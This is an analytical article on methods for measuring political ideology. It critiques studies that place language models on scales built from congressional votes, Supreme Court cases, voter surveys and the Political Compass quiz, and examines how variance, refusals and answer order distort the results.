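The probability of a yes vote is the sum of the two yes weights divided by the sum of all four. A member at the bill's exact location votes yes 73 per cent of the time, a member one point away 57 per cent, and a member three points away 12 per cent. The probability depends on the member's distance from the bill and not on which side the member is on, much as the absolute value of a score depends only on its distance from zero.

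Many bills divide the parties in the ordinary way, and the model can fit them by placing the bill's location beyond the range of the members, so that only one slope of the curve matters. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes that met the standard assumption exactly, positions from the two methods correlated at 0.999.

They then applied both models to 846 votes by 438 House members in 2019 and 2020. The two models gave most members similar positions. The standard model placed Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley and Tlaib among the moderates, while the new one ranked them as the most liberal members of the House. The next three largest disagreements also involved prominent progressives, including Pramila Jayapal, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The main Republican outliers were Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, who often vote against their party because a bill is not conservative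 enough.

Nearly 17 per cent of that House's votes had the pattern of support rising and then falling. In both chambers since 2007, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three by Congress. The correction makes much less difference for people who aren't at the ideological extremes. In an immigration survey of 2,621 people, the new model correctly predicted 45 per cent of answers on a five-point scale, and a standard model predicted 43 per cent.

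A critic could say that these Democrats are just less loyal to their party, and that loyalty should be measured on a separate dimension from ideology. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested their model on simulated votes with two unrelated dimensions, and it still recovered the main one. They concede that it could go wrong if disloyalty increased towards the ends of the scale, which is roughly what the critic suggests. The votes alone don't show which explanation is right. The best evidence that the four members were protesting from the left is what they said at the time. Tlaib, for instance, complained that one spending bill gave another windfall to the "military industrial complex".

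The same thing happens on the Supreme Court. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, a 2015 tax case, a centrist majority struck down part of Maryland's tax system. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they rejected the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan also dissented, but they accepted the doctrine and thought the majority applied it too strictly. This case gives a standard model almost no information about ideology, because liberals and conservatives were on both sides.

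### Language models in the House

Aldahoul and colleagues used ideal-point scaling to compare language models with politicians and judges. The first version of their study, from May 2025, covered 31 models, the bills of one Congress and 59 Supreme Court cases. The 2026 revision expanded this to 43 models, 1,221 bills and 1,749 cases.

Each prompt gave the model a role. As a member of the House, it read a description of a bill and chose yes, no or abstain. As a Supreme Court justice, it read a description of a case and usually chose "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". As an American voter, it answered a survey. The researchers set the models to produce their most probable answer each time to keep the results stable.

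The House prompt mentions no party or district. A real member knows who sponsored a bill, how party leaders want members to vote and what voters at home expect, whereas a language model has to infer any partisan meaning from the description. Many bill titles reveal little.

The role could also change the answers. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with the voter prompt, measuring agreement with the original answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement averaged about 0.77 when they reworded the instruction, 0.72 when they dropped the role, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model. These averages exclude ten models that took no position on more than half of the questions under at least one wording. The check supports the survey results fairly well, but the researchers did not repeat it for the House member or the justice.

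For Congress, the study scaled 42 models together with 1,327 members who had served since 2007. On the main left-right dimension, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties and lay to the left of the typical Republican. The most conservative models included GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4, and the most liberal included Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 MoE. The study describes the models as moderate on partisan issues, which is accurate in the weak sense that they scored somewhere in the wide gap between the parties.

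The scaling also produced a second dimension, which captures patterns that the main one misses. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret it as civil rights and social justice, and they report that the models are very liberal on it. In the 2025 version, the median model was more liberal than 86 per cent of Democrats in Congress.

The revised account of this dimension contradicts itself. It describes the positive end as conservative and mostly Republican, but then places most models "well above the Republican distribution" while calling them liberal. On that scale, the models would be to the right of the Republicans. Even with the sign corrected, a position outside the usual range of both parties might only mean that models combine votes in ways no legislator does. More generally, Lei and Rodriguez argue that adding dimensions to a scaling model often fails to fix a poor fit and makes the results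 harder to interpret.

### Moderate beside justices, liberal beside voters

Aldahoul and colleagues placed 40 models on the same scale as 16 Supreme Court justices who served between 2006 and 2026. They fixed Scalia at the conservative end and Ginsburg at the liberal end. They had the justices' votes for 1,444 of the 1,749 cases, so the other 305 help compare the models with each other but not with the justices. The published chart omits the eight models that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases.

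All the models in the chart were to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B were among those nearest the centre, while a few small models scored as more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson. The scale is less precise at the liberal end because liberal justices lost most of the close cases in this period, so their scores show which side they were on but not how far left they were.

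Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that most language models are "quite moderate" compared with the justices, but the models look very liberal next to voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale the researchers built from survey answers, and most resembled strong Democrats.

The choice of reference population is part of the explanation. Members of Congress stand far apart from one another on these scales, as do justices, so a respondent can fall in the middle and still be well to the left of the typical voter. But a different reference point alone would have left the models in the same order, and the order changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal in the survey, and the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. The votes and the survey answers evidently measured different things, at least for these models.

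The results for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, are a reason for caution about the ends of the scale as well. The 2025 version placed it slightly to the right of Brett Kavanaugh, as the most conservative model on the Supreme Court scale, but the revision placed it to the left of Jackson, among the most liberal. The cases, answer options and scaling method had all changed in between. An earlier test also found that its answers on bills changed with the order of the options, with agreement of −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Aldahoul and colleagues left the model out of their issue-by-issue tables because of problems like these, but it still sets the liberal end of the range in their results for Congress.

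### What the variances imply

The study also measured how regularly each model sided with one party. It scored a model's vote +1 if it matched most Republicans and −1 if it matched most Democrats, grouping justices by the party of the president who appointed them. The median model's scores had a variance of 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases, and Aldahoul and colleagues describe both as essentially an even split between the parties.

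That is true only of the cases. When every vote counts as +1 or −1, the variance of 0.99 on cases implies a split of about 55 to 45, but the variance of 0.66 on bills implies about 79 to 21. The median model's scores on bills therefore fell on one side nearly four times as often as on the other, though the variance doesn't show which side.

The human figures were much lower, at 0.19 for legislators and 0.30 for justices, but the researchers scored humans differently, so the gap may not mean that people are far more partisan than the models. A legislator received +1 for voting with their own party and −1 for defecting, so 0.19 means that the median legislator voted with the party about 95 per cent of the time. The equivalent rate for justices is about 92 per cent.

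The difference in scoring matters whenever the two parties agree. Many bills pass with support from both, and many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous. The study gives no rule for scoring a model's vote in these cases. Its chart shows whether the model matched the Republican majority, which suggests that joining a bipartisan majority counts as +1, but the study may have excluded such votes.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the liberal and conservative justices agree in half of all cases and split in the other half. A loyal liberal always votes with the liberals. A swing voter joins every unanimous decision and sides with each group in half of the contested cases. A third respondent decides every case by coin toss.

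| Respondent | Agrees with liberals | Agrees with conservatives | Variance, all cases | Variance, contested cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal liberal | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Swing voter | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The loyal liberal has the same variance as the coin-tosser if the unanimous cases count, and the swing voter does if they don't. Variance therefore can't separate all three under either method, but the two rates of agreement can. A variance of 0.99 is not enough to show that a model is a centrist.

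### Centrism or no partisan pattern?

In the study, most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often on the Supreme Court cases, which makes it unlikely that they were loyal liberals. The 2025 version also reports that the models agreed with both groups much less often than the justices did, and that they often disagreed with unanimous decisions. A swing voter would have joined those decisions, so the models looked more like the coin-tosser, though this evidence covers only 59 cases.

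The models still answered consistently. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, the median agreement between a model's answers on the court cases was 0.88. The typical model was therefore not answering at random but responding to something in the description, though this had little to do with the division between liberal and conservative justices. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. This seems plausible for a dispute like the one over Maryland's taxes, where even the justices did not divide by ideology.

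A middle position on the Court scale therefore seems to reflect mainly the lack of a partisan voting pattern rather than views between those of the two blocs.

The bills are harder to interpret, because at least three kinds of respondent could produce a variance of 0.66:

- If the researchers counted only contested bills, the median model sided with one party about 79 per cent of the time, which is a clear lean.
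- If they counted all bills, a centrist who joined every bipartisan majority and divided the rest evenly would have a variance of 0.66 when the parties agreed on 58 per cent of them.
- A perfectly loyal Democrat would also have a variance of 0.66 if the parties agreed on 21 per cent.

The loyal Democrat is the least likely of these. In the 2025 analysis of a single Congress, every model was closer to one party than the other, but for most models, the rates of agreement with the two parties differed less than they did for members of Congress. Determining whether the models lean toward a party or are centrist would require knowing the scoring rule, how many bills were bipartisan and how each model voted on the contested ones.

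Even a complete voting record would not show whether a model rejected a health bill for covering too few people or too many. Ocasio-Cortez's public statements explain her votes, but the language models in this study gave only the name of an option.

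## Language models and American voters, issue by issue

Unlike a voting record, a survey grouped by topic shows which issues a respondent gives liberal or conservative answers on. Aldahoul and colleagues asked their models 46 yes/no policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and told each model to answer as an American voter. About 60,000 people took the same survey, which Fowler and colleagues had used under an earlier name.

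Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics offset each other. Their survey data support this for a few models. Most of the others show little overall moderation, because their positions lie mainly to the left of the median voter's.

### A separate scale for each issue

The survey has eight questions each on police and government spending, six each on gun control and abortion, five on climate, and four each on immigration and healthcare. Aldahoul and colleagues label the remaining five "executive orders" in one place and "miscellaneous" in another. Typical questions are whether the government should ban assault rifles, turn Medicare into a single public health programme for all Americans, or cut legal immigration by half over ten years.

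For each issue, the researchers used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the answers that best spreads respondents out along a line. They fitted it to the human respondents alone, so adding or removing a model does not change the scale. They then rescaled each score s:

position = (s − D) / (R − D)

D is the average score of people who call themselves strong Democrats, and R is the average for those who call themselves strong Republicans. The scale sets D to 0 and R to 1. A negative position is further left than the average strong Democrat, though some strong Democrats may be further left still.

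Because positions are measured in units of the gap between the parties, the same raw distance can produce different scores on different issues. Suppose a model's raw score is half a point to the left of the average strong Democrat. Its position is −0.125 if the parties are four points apart, but −1 if they are half a point apart. An extreme score may therefore mean that the parties nearly agree on an issue, rather than that the model is far from everyone.

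Something like this probably happened when the researchers repeated the exercise with 40 questions from the 2024 survey. On a group of questions about Supreme Court topics, the median voter is at 0.98, almost level with the average strong Republican, while several models are at −1.51. That gap is two and a half times the distance between the parties, which is hard to take literally.

The scales are also coarse, because four yes/no questions allow only 16 patterns of answers. On immigration, 20 of the 39 models in the published table score exactly 0.00, nine score 0.50 and four score 0.94. These steps suggest that changing one answer can move a model about half the distance between the parties.

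The Cooperative Election Study's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the survey as representing all adults in the country, so the table's "median voter" is the median adult, including people who don't vote. Each issue also has its own median, and perhaps nobody holds all eight of those positions. A real voter whose positions average out near the middle could be far from the median on most issues.

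### Three models compared with the median voter

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, have almost the same average position as the median voter, but OpenAI's GPT-4o does not. The issue positions below come from Aldahoul and colleagues' table. The last two rows are not in their study and were calculated from their figures with simple arithmetic.

| Issue | Median voter | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
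|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.05 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.52 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Average position | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
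| Average distance from the median voter | 0 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Sonnet is 0.72 to the right of the median voter on gun control, slightly further right than the average strong Republican. On healthcare it is 0.60 to the left of the median voter, further left than the average strong Democrat. Across the eight issues, its gaps to the right total 1.46 and its gaps to the left total 1.15. These mostly cancel, so on average Sonnet is 0.04 to the right of the median voter. Ignoring direction, the average gap is 0.33 per issue.

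A respondent who matched the average strong Democrat on every issue would be 0.30 from the median voter on average, and one who matched the average strong Republican would be 0.70 away. Sonnet's answers are therefore about as far from the median voter's as a strong Democrat's, even though its average looks centrist. Haiku's answers are about half as far away, and its only large gap is on immigration, which may be due to a single question.

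GPT-4o is to the left of the median voter on all eight issues, so its average distance from that voter is 0.52 whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging. The average position is therefore a fair summary for this model.

Positive and negative scores offset each other most clearly in Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE, which averages 0.28. It scores 1.45 on police and 1.13 on gun control, but −0.65 on climate and −0.21 on healthcare. Its average distance from the median voter is 0.57, more than GPT-4o's.

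Aldahoul and colleagues score overall ideology differently from these simple averages. They ran a single principal component analysis on all 46 questions, which gives more weight to the questions that divide respondents most clearly. Every model falls on the Democratic side of that scale. The simple average gives the four healthcare questions together as much weight as the eight on police, but other choices are just as defensible. Weighting each issue by its number of questions leaves Sonnet at 0.34 but moves Haiku from 0.32, just right of the median voter, to 0.28, just left.

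Sonnet's profile also depends partly on the prompt. When Aldahoul and colleagues dropped the instruction to answer as a voter, the agreement between Sonnet's new and original answers was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4o. If Sonnet's answers split about 70 to 30, 0.64 means that roughly seven answers in 45 changed, which is enough to move several issue positions a long way.

The 2024 survey offers a rough check with different questions. Sonnet is again far to the right on guns, which that survey's table groups with police, at 0.99 against the median voter's 0.08. But it scores −0.21 on abortion, compared with 0.70 in the 2022 survey, and −0.04 on immigration, compared with 0.50. Its average over the nine groups of questions is again close to the median voter's, at 0.27 against 0.30, and its average distance is 0.23. Sonnet's position on guns therefore seems fairly robust, while its position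 on abortion depends on the survey's questions.

### How much of the distance cancels?

Sonnet and Phi 3.5 MoE could be typical or unusual. Counting positions across all 39 models in the table gives a better idea:

| Issue | Left of average strong Democrat | Right of average strong Republican | Right of median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 35 models | 0 | 1 |
| Gun control | 4 | 5 | 20 |
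| Immigration | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Abortion | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| Climate | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Police | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| Government spending | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| All 312 positions | 168 (54%) | 12 (4%) | 69 (22%) |

About half of all positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, who is at zero on the scale, and very few are to the right of the average strong Republican. Most of the 168 positions left of zero are only slightly so, with 139 within 0.3 of it. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same position, −0.21, almost certainly because they gave the same four answers.

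The models are not uniformly liberal. About half are to the right of the median voter on gun control, and more than 40 per cent are on immigration and abortion. These are the issues where offsetting can happen. No model is to the right of the median voter on spending or executive orders, and only Haiku is on healthcare.

The average distance between a model's position and the median voter's is 0.40. Averaging each model's positions before dropping the sign lowers the figure to 0.25, because gaps to the left and right partly cancel. A bit more than a third of the typical distance cancels this way, and the rest is a shared lean. About 81 per cent of the total distance is to the left of the median voter.

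Only four models have an average position within 0.05 of the median voter's: Haiku, Sonnet, Phi 3.5 MoE and Falcon 3. Falcon 3, a small model, has an average distance of 0.38, mainly because of its positions on abortion (1.23) and immigration (0.94). Three of these four apparent centrists are at least as far from the median voter, issue by issue, as an average strong Democrat, which supports the claim about offsetting for models that look centrist on average. The other 35 models average at least 0.09 to the left of the median voter, and most of them at least 0.2.

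Two of the three offsetting models also gave less stable answers than most. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction, Falcon 3's agreement with its original answers was 0.52 and Phi 3.5 MoE's was 0.65, against an average of 0.77 for the models that answered regularly. Unstable answers fall on both sides and cancel out, as random answers do, so some of the apparent conflict between these models' positions may be noise.

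The models look moderate mainly on the scales for Congress and the Supreme Court, but the evidence that their strong positions offset each other comes from the survey, where most of them look liberal. Strong positions on survey questions cannot directly explain a middling score on bills, because the bills involve different questions and a different prompt. Testing the explanation would require sorting the bills by topic and checking whether the same models vote with Republicans on some topics and with Democrats on others.

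### More consistent than the median voter

The average model's answers are less politically mixed than the median voter's, which counts against Aldahoul and colleagues' claim that the models offset strong positions "much like moderate voters". The variance of the models' answers averages 0.60, close to that of strong partisans, compared with 0.75 for weak partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. The median voter gives about 12 of the 46 answers on the side they take less often and the average model about eight, so fewer of a typical model's answers cancel out.

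The 2025 version of the study found the same pattern among fewer models, but two models were more mixed than the median voter. About 12 per cent of voters were more consistent than the most consistent model, and few models had the near-perfect consistency of the most partisan people.

A second measure in the 2025 version suggested the opposite. The researchers placed voters and models on one scale using item response theory and used the standard deviation of each estimate to measure inconsistency. By this measure, GPT-4o was still the most consistent model and an earlier Claude Sonnet was close to the average strong partisan, but most of the other models were less consistent than the median voter. The two measures can differ because variance depends only on how many answers fall on each side, whereas the standard deviation also depends on which answers break the pattern. A liberal who gives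 a conservative answer to a question that divides the parties almost perfectly is harder to place on the scale than one who gives a conservative answer that many other liberals also give.

Variance also doesn't show how the minority answers are distributed across issues. Suppose a model gives 38 liberal answers and eight conservative ones. If all eight conservative answers are on police, the model is solidly conservative on police and solidly liberal on everything else. If there is one on each issue, the model is mostly liberal everywhere, but its variance is the same. The table of issue positions can distinguish these cases, and it shows some of both. Calme 3.3 3B, a small open model, is at 1.22 on police but near or below zero on most other issues, while GPT-4o has no position to the right of zero.

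### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to continue text, producing a base model. They then usually train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, so it behaves like an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared both versions of three models on the 2022 questions, asking each question ten times and keeping the most common answer.

They published the variance and the percentage of conservative answers. The counts below follow from those two figures.

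| Model | Base: conservative answers | Base: variance | Tuned: conservative answers | Tuned: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

In the published table, 37 per cent of the questions that Falcon's base version answered received conservative answers. The variance is consistent with that figure only if it is a share of all 46 questions. The model answered 41 of them, and 41 per cent of those answers were conservative.

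All three tuned versions give around four liberal answers for each conservative one. Two of the base versions split almost evenly, which makes their averages look moderate. This is not good evidence that they held centrist positions before tuning, because a base model often handles survey questions badly. It has not learned to treat a prompt as a question that needs an answer. Random answers could easily include 17 conservative ones out of 41, or 21 out of 45.

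Unlike the other two models, Llama 3.1 70B already had a liberal lean in its base version, and tuning strengthened it. The base version gave 12 conservative answers out of 46, and choosing by coin toss would produce 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. Llama is much larger than the other two, and a larger base model may be better at connecting the question to an answer, but with only three models this is a guess. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and had not registered it in advance.

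Tuning made these models' answers more consistent and their lean easier to see, but it is less clear whether tuning caused the lean. Asking the base models the same questions with the options in a different order would be one way to find out. If Qwen's even split comes from a tendency to pick the first option, its answers will change with the order.

### When a refusal looks like a strong opinion

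Some models refuse to answer political questions, even in the role of a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues left Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral Nemo out of the issue table because of frequent refusals, unstable answers or sensitivity to the order of the options.

GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, remained in the analysis. In the tests of different wordings, it gave usable answers to about 19 per cent of the questions when the researchers reworded the instruction, and to none when they dropped the role. It has some of the most extreme positions in the table, at −1.23 on spending, −0.90 on healthcare and 1.92 on immigration. Its average distance from the median voter is 0.99, far more than any other model's, while its average position is −0.03. Taken at face value, these figures would make GLM 5 Turbo the best example of a model with extreme positions on individual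 issues but an ordinary average.

The pattern looks more like an error in how the scale treats missing answers. On healthcare, 32 models score −0.21, which is probably the score for giving the liberal answer to all four questions. A respondent who answers only yes or no cannot score further left than that. But GLM 5 Turbo scores −0.90, and the only other model to the left of −0.21 is GPT-OSS 120B, which also left many questions unanswered in the wording tests.

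Principal component analysis needs a number for every answer. If the data code yes as 1, no as 2 and a refusal as 0, a refusal counts as a more emphatic yes than any respondent can give. Refusals would then push a model to the left on issues where yes is the liberal answer, such as expanding Medicare, and to the right where yes is the conservative answer, such as cutting legal immigration. GLM 5 Turbo's positions fit this pattern and are hard to produce with ordinary answers, though this does not prove that the researchers coded refusals this way.

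Qwen 3.5 35B has a similar profile, with −1.00 on spending and 1.94 on abortion, but there is less evidence about it because it is missing from the wording tests. Without these two models, nine of the remaining 296 positions (3 per cent) are to the right of the average strong Republican, and the share to the left of the average strong Democrat stays at 54 per cent. Excluding them therefore changes the most dramatic individual cases but hardly changes the overall picture.

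The problem also affects the comparison between the survey and the voting records. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the models that looked conservative on bills and liberal in the survey, and its refusals may explain part of that reversal.

Several other models took their positions only because the prompt assigned them the role of a voter. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to 36 per cent of the questions without the role and to 15 per cent when the researchers asked it to answer as a language model. GPT 5.4 answered almost everything both ways, but its agreement with its original answers fell to 0.57 without the role and 0.55 as a language model. Its position as a voter is therefore a poor guide to how it answers without the role.

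### The limit that mainstream questions set

The survey could not have shown that any model holds a radical position, meaning one far outside what most Americans accept, even if every model had answered every question. Its questions concern proposals that are already part of national politics and have many supporters and opponents.

More models go beyond the average strong Republican on gun control than on any other issue. One of the gun-control questions is about making concealed-carry permits easier to get. AP-NORC (2022), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about a bigger step, a state law letting people carry guns in public without a permit. Of 1,373 respondents, 29 per cent were in favour and 57 per cent were against, so support for the study's milder proposal can hardly count as a fringe view.

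Another question is about banning assault rifles. Stanford Public Pulse's *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines*, a review of American polls, reports that 50 per cent of adults supported a ban and 45 per cent opposed it in one 2022 survey, and that registered voters were tied at 47 per cent in a 2024 survey. Neither answer is unusual. Someone who opposes the ban might want slightly different rules for rifles or no gun laws at all, but the survey records the same answer for both views.

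A model can score as more extreme than the average strong partisan by giving a series of such ordinary answers. Strong Democrats don't all agree, so their average on healthcare includes some conservative answers. A model that always gives the liberal answer will be to the left of that average without supporting anything that many strong Democrats oppose. At −0.21, the model probably holds the same position as many of them. Here an extreme score comes from consistency, much as it did for Broockman's legislator with two mild conservative views.

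The questions therefore limit what a score can show. A model that argues for a public insurance programme and one that argues for abolishing private medicine would both give the liberal answer to all four healthcare questions and score −0.21. GPT-4o answered yes to expanding Medicare to everyone and to importing prescription drugs, and its score is consistent with either position.

The ceiling may also make models look more alike than they are. The 32 models with identical healthcare positions might differ if the survey also asked about closing private hospitals or fixing doctors' pay, or they might all reject those ideas. Adding more unpopular proposals would help, but they would have to come from both the left and the right. In AP-NORC's poll, 75 per cent of respondents wanted a minimum age of 21 for buying any gun and only 14 per cent opposed it, so a model that answered no would be in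 a small minority, while one that answered yes could be anywhere from the centre to the far left.

### What changed in the 2026 revision

The title of the 2025 version called language models "often politically extreme". Its abstract attributed their moderate overall scores to "offsetting extreme views" on specific topics. The 2026 title omits "often politically extreme", and the revised abstract refers instead to "strongly partisan expressed positions".

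The new wording is closer to the evidence. "Strongly partisan" describes a model relative to the average strong Democrat or Republican, which the issue scales can measure, whereas "extreme" suggests that its positions lie outside ordinary politics, which the questions cannot test. "Expressed positions" also no longer suggests that a model has views of its own. Similarly, the revised discussion replaces the models' partisan "preferences" with partisan "positioning", and the revision stresses that different roles and instructions can change the results.

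The examples also changed. In 2025, the main example of offsetting was Mistral Nemo, which the researchers described as strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and police. They also found that its answers to the 2022 survey depended heavily on the order of the options. When they shuffled the options, its agreement was 0.53, while most models scored above 0.75. The revision leaves Mistral Nemo and three other models out of the issue table.

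Llama 3.2 1B, another of the four, had an agreement of −0.01 under shuffling, no better than chance. The revision still lists its answers in favour of halving legal immigration and spending $25 billion more on border security as examples of model output, though those answers may reflect only which option came first.

The 2025 version also named the most conservative of eight models on each of several issues, including a DeepSeek model on government spending and a Grok model on climate. A model could rank as the most conservative of the eight without being conservative. In the 2026 table, the two DeepSeek models score −0.05 and −0.24 on spending, both to the left of the average strong Democrat. On climate, Grok 3 scores 0.13, almost exactly the median voter's score, and Grok 4 scores −0.02.

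The revision kept the claim that offsetting positions explain the models' moderate scores. On the 2022 questions, that explanation fits Sonnet and Phi 3.5 MoE reasonably well but does not fit GPT-4o at all.

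## Political Compass answers from eight open models

The Political Compass is an online quiz that asks respondents whether they "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" with 62 statements. Unlike a yes/no survey, it records how strongly respondents answer as well as which side they take. Debevc and colleagues gave the quiz to eight language models and measured the strength and direction of their answers separately. The smallest model gave mostly strong answers with no overall direction. One of the largest gave much milder answers when prompted to be a centrist, but it stayed on the same side of most statements.

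A strong answer on the Political Compass expresses emphatic agreement or disagreement, but not necessarily a radical position. For example, a respondent who strongly agrees that all authority should be questioned may want anything from tougher parliamentary committees to anarchy.

The eight models come from two families released in 2025, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The Gemma models have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the Qwen models have 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. Anyone can download and run these models, so the researchers could read the probability that each model gave to each answer.

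### How the quiz turns answers into a position

The quiz gives each respondent two coordinates between −10 and +10. The economic one runs from left to right, and the social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The website does not publish its scoring rule, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it. They filled in the quiz 372 times with random answers, recorded the coordinates that came back, and looked for weights that would reproduce them:

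coordinate = constant + the sum of the weights of the chosen answers

Weights fitted to 322 of the completed quizzes predicted the scores on the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points, so a simple sum describes the scoring almost perfectly.

Eighteen statements affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining statement, which says that a genuine free market requires restrictions on "predator multinationals", affects neither. The researchers changed the answer to this statement on the website, and both coordinates stayed the same.

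The economic axis has fewer statements than the social axis, so each one affects the score more. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for a social statement. One set of random answers would typically land about 2 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A single economic score of −2 could therefore come from a mild left-wing lean or from random answers.

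To reduce this kind of noise, Debevc and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the four answers to each statement and calculated the average coordinate they imply, rather than asking for a single answer. They also varied the prompt in eight ways, including its language, its instructions and the letters or numbers that marked the options. These variations allow 134,400 combinations when the prompt also assigns a role. The researchers drew 300 that covered the possibilities evenly, and repeated the process for each model, role and one of three levels of numerical precision. Each set of 300 prompts produced 18,600 answers.

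Changing the language (14 were tested) often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. On average across all prompts, the larger models leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions, while the smallest ones stayed near the centre.

### Why blind answering leads to the centre

Language models sometimes favour the first option in a list, or the letter A, whatever it stands for. Debevc and colleagues dealt with this by presenting the options in four versions. With the letters A to D, the versions work like this:

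| Version | First option shown | Option marked A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Answers reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first option, or always picks A, will strongly disagree with every statement in two versions and strongly agree with every statement in the other two. These opposite answers cancel when the researchers average the versions, so the model lands at the quiz's origin, (0, 0). Random guessing also averages to that point.

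Without the reordering, a preference for the first option would look like a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always chose the first option would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. Identical answers cancel out on the economic axis because agreement moves the score left on nine statements and right on nine. They don't fully cancel on the social axis, where the statements split 31 to 12.

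Reordering the answer options solves one problem but makes a model that ignores the statements look like a centrist. It also does not detect a model that agrees with everything. Such a model would still score some distance from the origin on the social axis, because reordering the options does not change what "agree" means.

### Strength and direction, one statement at a time

To tell apart the possible reasons for a score near the origin, Debevc and colleagues took the model's most probable answer to each statement and calculated two shares:

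- Extremeness is the share of answers that are "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".
- Directional agreement is the share of answers that move the coordinate towards a chosen target. When a prompt assigns a political role, the target is that role's position. For models with no role or a centrist one, the target is the libertarian left, which the researchers chose in advance because earlier studies had found a lean in that direction.

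Extremeness is closely related to folding scores before averaging them. If the four answers are scored −2, −1, +1 and +2, their average distance from zero is 1 plus the extremeness. This average can't fall below 1 because the quiz has no neutral option.

Random answers would score 0.50 on both measures, since two of the four options are strong and two lie on each side. Always agreeing would produce a directional agreement of up to 0.72 on the social axis, because agreeing points in one direction on 31 statements and in the other on 12. Debevc and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the share separately for each group of statements and averaging the two.

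The results for the economic statements show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Model | Extremeness, no role | Extremeness, centrist | Directional agreement, no role | Directional agreement, centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
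| Qwen 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

When given no role, Gemma 3 1B has the highest extremeness and the lowest directional agreement of the eight models. Nearly four in five of its answers are strong, but they point left exactly as often as right. Its directional agreement is 0.50 on both axes in every role, so its place near the centre is not evidence of centrist positions.

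Gemma 3 1B's extremeness of 0.79 may reflect a preference for the ends of the answer list, or for the letters that go with them, rather than strong opinions. In all four versions of the quiz, the two strong answers are at the ends of the list, so a model that always picked the first option would score 1 and one that always picked the second would score 0. The chance level of 0.50 applies to random guessing, not to a preference for certain positions. Shuffling the answers into all 24 possible orders would help to show whether the model favours the position or the word "strongly".

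Among the larger models, answers favour one side more consistently as model size increases, but they do not become more extreme. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B both give strong answers to 61 per cent of the economic statements, but the larger model gives left-leaning answers to about 13 of the 18 and the smaller one to about 10. Similarly, models looked more partisan than the average partisan on the survey questions mainly because they gave ordinary answers consistently.

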